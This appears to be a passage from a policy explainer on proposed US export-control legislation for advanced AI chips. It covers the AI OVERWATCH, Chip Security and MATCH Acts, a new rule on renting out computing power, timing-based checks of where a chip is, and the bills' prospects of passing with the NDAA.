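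The Senate treats itself as a continuing body because only a third of its members face election at a time, so there is a stronger case that its subpoenas remain in force in January. It is harder to infer who will control the Senate from the Democrats' victories, because they needed a net gain of four seats there. Either Scott or Warren would probably lead the Banking Committee, and both want to pursue Nvidia. Tillis, who pushed for the Lutnick subpoena, did not run for reelection and leaves the Senate on January 3, which is 17 days after Lutnick is due to testify.

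## The export-control bills Congress could pass

When the chairmen of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP released Huang's transcript, they said Congress must pass export-control legislation before the end of the year, but neither committee named a bill. They almost certainly meant three that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Mast introduced the House version of AI OVERWATCH in December 2025, and Moolenaar was an original cosponsor of the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers attach bills to it that might never get a separate vote.

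By July 2026, Mast's committee had advanced versions of all three bills with support from both parties, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, did not back the measures until December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's was the only approval negotiators needed, and that he gave it shortly before he opened Huang's Senate hearing. The hearing therefore can't have persuaded him, though the House interview two days earlier may have helped.

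| Measure | What it would do | Who would have to comply | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review other sales | Chipmakers and resellers | Leaders have agreed to put it in the NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check whether someone has diverted an exported chip | Exporters of advanced AI chips | Same |
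| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron | Same |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control the renting of chips over the internet | Cloud providers | Passed the House in January 2026; related language is in AI OVERWATCH |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over Chinese ones | Chipmakers | Dropped from last year's NDAA and absent from this year's package |

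### The Blackwell ban and congressional review

The ban on selling Blackwell chips to China is currently a Commerce Department policy, which the department can change without asking Congress. It did this for the H200 in January 2026, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that runs the export controls.)

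AI OVERWATCH would put the Blackwell ban into law. Unless the final text includes a waiver, the department could not license a sale during those 18 months even if the president wanted one. Senator Jim Banks introduced the Senate version in April with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. It forbids blanket approvals and requires a license for each export of an advanced AI chip to a "country of concern," a group that includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

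If Trump signed the bill this month, the 18-month ban would end in June 2028, while he is still president. Nvidia will be selling newer chips by then, and Blackwell will be a generation behind and easier to approve for export, much as the H200 was in December 2025. The ban would mostly delay that decision, although 18 months is a long time in AI.

For advanced chips below that level, Congress would get 30 days to block a license, Faisal reported, similar to its review of large arms sales. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by a vote of one chamber or a committee, so a measure to block a license would have to pass both chambers and go to the president, who could veto it. Since the president's own administration would have approved the sale, Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop it. Congress has never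 blocked an arms sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, but President Reagan vetoed the resolution and the Senate fell one vote short of an override.

The review would still tell Congress about sales before they happened. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported in late November that documents showed the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. The bill would have required the administration to give Congress time to object first. An administration might also hesitate to approve a sale it would have to defend publicly within a month.

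Anyone who broke the ban would presumably face the penalties in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the current chip rules. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. For other violations, the Commerce Department can impose a civil fine of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from receiving American goods, which may be the worst penalty for a data center operator.

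### How to check where a chip is

The Chip Security Act addresses the illegal diversion of chips after a legal sale. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as practicable with techniques feasible at enactment.

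The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Periodic audits of the buyer's data center would count, so the department could probably satisfy the bill with inspections alone, even though people often describe it as a chip-tracking bill.

The best-known way to verify location over the internet uses the speed of light:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
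2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves that this particular chip is answering.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 500 kilometers. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers away, and a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

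The method is therefore good at ruling out Shanghai as a chip's location but poor at pinpointing where the chip is. A circle of 500 kilometers around Singapore includes much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia. Cables also bend and routers add delays, so a chip that hasn't been moved can look farther away than it is. The check works worst near China's borders. A chip in Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a server would need to be very close to the chip to rule out a move across the border.

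A smuggler could also try to extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from a different machine in Singapore, which would be difficult but would defeat the check. Or the smuggler could keep the chip off the internet. A chip that stops responding is suspicious, but chips also stop responding when they break or their owner turns them off. Satellite positioning would be more precise in principle, but its signals are weak indoors and fairly easy to fake.

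If the department chose inspections instead, Rehman points out that "periodic" visits need not be random, so an operator who knew the date could move the evidence first. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the criticism is sound. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this. Rehman also objects to the one-year deadline, which is longer than the one in the bill's original 2025 text, though the department could act sooner.

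Nvidia has started to do some of this itself. On November 30, the day before Huang's House interview, it announced that it would require customers outside the US that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reported that the software can track processors for US government audits. A voluntary system can start immediately, but Nvidia can also change it when Congress stops paying attention.

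### Renting chips and the November rule

Export controls were written for things that move. A chip counts as an "item" under these controls, so sending it to another country or handing it to a new user abroad can require a license. A Chinese company that rents time on a chip in Singapore sends data over the internet and gets results back, but never receives the chip. The Commerce Department has long held that supplying computing power this way is not in itself an export.

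Since November 2023, the department has required exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. On May 31, 2026, it confirmed that this requirement still applied, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). But in the same guidance, BIS (2026) said that genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using the chips they had. A Chinese company needed a license to send Blackwell chips to its own subsidiary in Malaysia, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company.

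The administration's rule, filed on November 16 and in effect three days later, was meant to close this gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule controls the chips on their way to the data center. A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries.

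"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a Blackwell B200 about 36,000, so the limit is around 760 H100s or 330 B200s. That many B200s would fill fewer than five of the 72-chip racks that Megaspeed advertised. DeepSeek trained the V3 model it released in late 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same score as the H100, so the limit is a bit over a third of that cluster.

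Data centers that operate as one system count together toward the limit. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centers. That would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but much better for running a finished model for customers.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the US. Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those five countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Data centers already renting significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

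The department can cut off new chips to a data center that rents them out, but its authority over the rentals themselves is less clear. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable," so data centers may challenge them in court. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by adding remote access to the Export Control Reform Act. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not voted on it. AI OVERWATCH now includes language on remote access that Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supports.

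The rule's history is a good argument for a statute. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported on November 11, in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, that according to their sources Trump had approved action three times while Lutnick held it up. When the rule came out, BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A bureau rarely tells the public that someone else wrote its rule, and BIS seems to have been trying to avoid either credit or blame.

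A later administration could also drop the rule, which would be much easier than undoing a statute. President Biden's officials introduced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, Trump's officials announced in May that they would not enforce it, and the November rule formally repealed most of it.

### One shipment through Singapore

Suppose a Singapore company orders 125 servers with eight Blackwell chips each. It says it will use the 1,000 chips in its own data center, but it has secretly agreed to send them to a buyer in Shanghai.

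Before November, the seller usually needed no license to ship to a Singapore company without a Chinese parent. It now needs one, so an official would review the order before anything shipped. The official might ask who owns the company, who its customers are and whether the data center has enough electricity for 125 servers. A careless front company would fail these checks, but one with a real building and a plausible business plan could pass, because the official would mostly see documents that the buyer had prepared. AI OVERWATCH would probably have no effect at this point, because the declared destination is Singapore, which is not a country of concern, so Congress would have no Chinese sale to review.

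The servers arrive in Singapore and the company turns them on. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act this month, its requirements may not apply until December 2027. If the department had chosen timing checks by then, the chips would respond from Singapore in a few milliseconds, and the results would look normal.

Then the company unplugs the servers and ships them to Shanghai. This is already illegal, and AI OVERWATCH would keep it illegal even if the department changed its policy. But no bill would physically stop the shipment, and Singapore could prosecute the company only for lying when it bought the servers.

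The Chip Security Act would matter most at this stage. All 1,000 chips would stop responding, and if the new owner put them online, their replies would take at least 38 milliseconds. Nvidia or the department could notice within days. By comparison, the Megaspeed investigation has taken about two years without publicly tracing any chips. If the department had chosen audits instead, it might learn nothing until the next visit.

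The chips would still be in Shanghai, and they would still work because the bill does not require an off switch. The department could blacklist the Singapore company and stop its next order. That would help little against a smuggler who wanted only 1,000 chips and then dissolved the company, but much more against one with billions of dollars of orders over two years, which investigators suspect Megaspeed of being.

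The company could also leave the servers in Singapore and rent them to the buyer in Shanghai. A thousand B200s score about 36 million, three times the limit, so the seller would need a license if it knew about the plan. If the company rented out only 300 of them, it would stay under the limit.

The MATCH Act aims to limit China's ability to make its own chips. It would restrict the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give the US's partners 150 days to bring their own controls into line. It would not affect this shipment, and would affect smuggling only indirectly. If it works, Chinese buyers will have fewer domestic chips to choose from and will probably pay smugglers more.

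The largest gap in the Chip Security Act is the chips already abroad. Its requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a server that has been in a Malaysian data center since 2024 could stay there without any new mechanism. Nvidia might be able to add timing checks to some older chips with a software update, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

### Objections and replies

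Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration as recently as September to remove or soften the chip provisions. Huang's position seems to have shifted since then. At the Senate hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

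Nvidia's main public objection to tracking has been security. In August 2025 it argued that chips should have no "kill switches" or "backdoors," because hackers and hostile governments would eventually exploit them. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier over alleged tracking features in the H20, so the company also had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers. The security argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a timing check, in which the chip only signs a number and gives nobody control over it. Still, any new software on a chip can contain mistakes, and a record of where the world's AI chips are would be worth stealing.

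The industry has also questioned whether tracking is practical. But according to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported that Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who sponsors the bill, that its tracking requirements were technically doable. That largely answers the feasibility objection, but tracking could still be expensive. Timing checks need a network of trusted servers and people to investigate false alarms. Audits would probably cost more per chip, because someone has to travel to the data center and read serial numbers.

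Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers could protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Nvidia has less to lose in China than it did a year ago. It has told investors to expect no revenue there, and it has stopped selling licensed H200s, Faisal reported, although sales of weaker chips still brought in $2.4 billion last quarter. The main thing Nvidia would lose from an 18-month Blackwell ban is the chance of a better deal from Trump. That chance could be worth a lot if Huang is right that Chinese customers will switch to Huawei for good.

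ASML has more current business at stake, since it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators have already softened the MATCH Act for companies like ASML, which would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned that work outright. Beijing objects to all three bills and called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an obvious interest in saying so, but it can also disrupt those supply chains itself. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts.

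The White House has wanted to preserve the president's freedom to act. It backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove the GAIN AI Act from last year's NDAA, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed AI OVERWATCH in January. Trump has treated access to chips as something he can offer or withhold in negotiations with Xi Jinping, and he can't offer Blackwell if the law forbids it. The constitutional argument for leaving this power with the president is weak, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, but the practical argument is better, since a president can respond to a Chinese concession in a day and Congress can't.

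Banks's office has replied that the bill only puts the administration's existing ban into law for 18 months. If Trump intends to keep Blackwell out of China anyway, the bill would hardly constrain him. Its sponsors presumably want it because they aren't sure he will.

Conservatives are divided on the issue. In August, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action urged House leaders to keep the three bills in the NDAA (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Banks also cited a Reagan Institute survey, published on the day of the Senate hearing, and told his audience that over 60% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China. The survey found that 57% supported such limits and 36% opposed them. His figure fits a different question in the survey, on whether chip trade policy should put preventing a Chinese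 military advantage first, to which 64% said yes.

### The votes and the time left

The three bills will probably pass or fail with the NDAA. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate's had cleared only a committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). This needn't stop the NDAA, since in several recent years the leaders of the two armed services committees have negotiated a final text without waiting for the full Senate to pass its own.

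The chip provisions are most at risk before the final NDAA text comes out. The GAIN AI Act was in the Senate's NDAA last year, but negotiators dropped it from the final version. Once leaders publish a text, members usually have to accept or reject all of it, and few want to vote against military pay over a chip clause. Bloomberg reported that the text could appear within days of Scott's approval. On the weekend after the hearing, Banks still described the chip measures as something the Senate was "about to do."

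The House can pass the final text by a simple majority if it first adopts a rule for the debate, or by two-thirds without one. The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate and then a simple majority to pass the bill. Last year, negotiators had published the final text by December 7, the House passed it 312 to 112 on December 10, and the Senate passed it 77 to 20 a week later, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). Trump signed it the next day. The same pace this year would get the bill to him around December 18.

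Trump could veto it. He vetoed the NDAA in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021, two days before its term ended. An override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and last year's margins would have been large enough.

But Congress has to get the NDAA to Trump by December 22, or he could block it by not signing it. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and after that date the ten days would run past the end of this Congress on January 3.

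A bill left out of the NDAA will be much harder to pass. The Remote Access Security Act needs only Senate passage, but unless every senator agrees to skip the usual steps, it would need 60 votes and several days of floor time during the busiest weeks of the year. The other bills would need floor votes in both chambers. Any bill that has not become law by January 3 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
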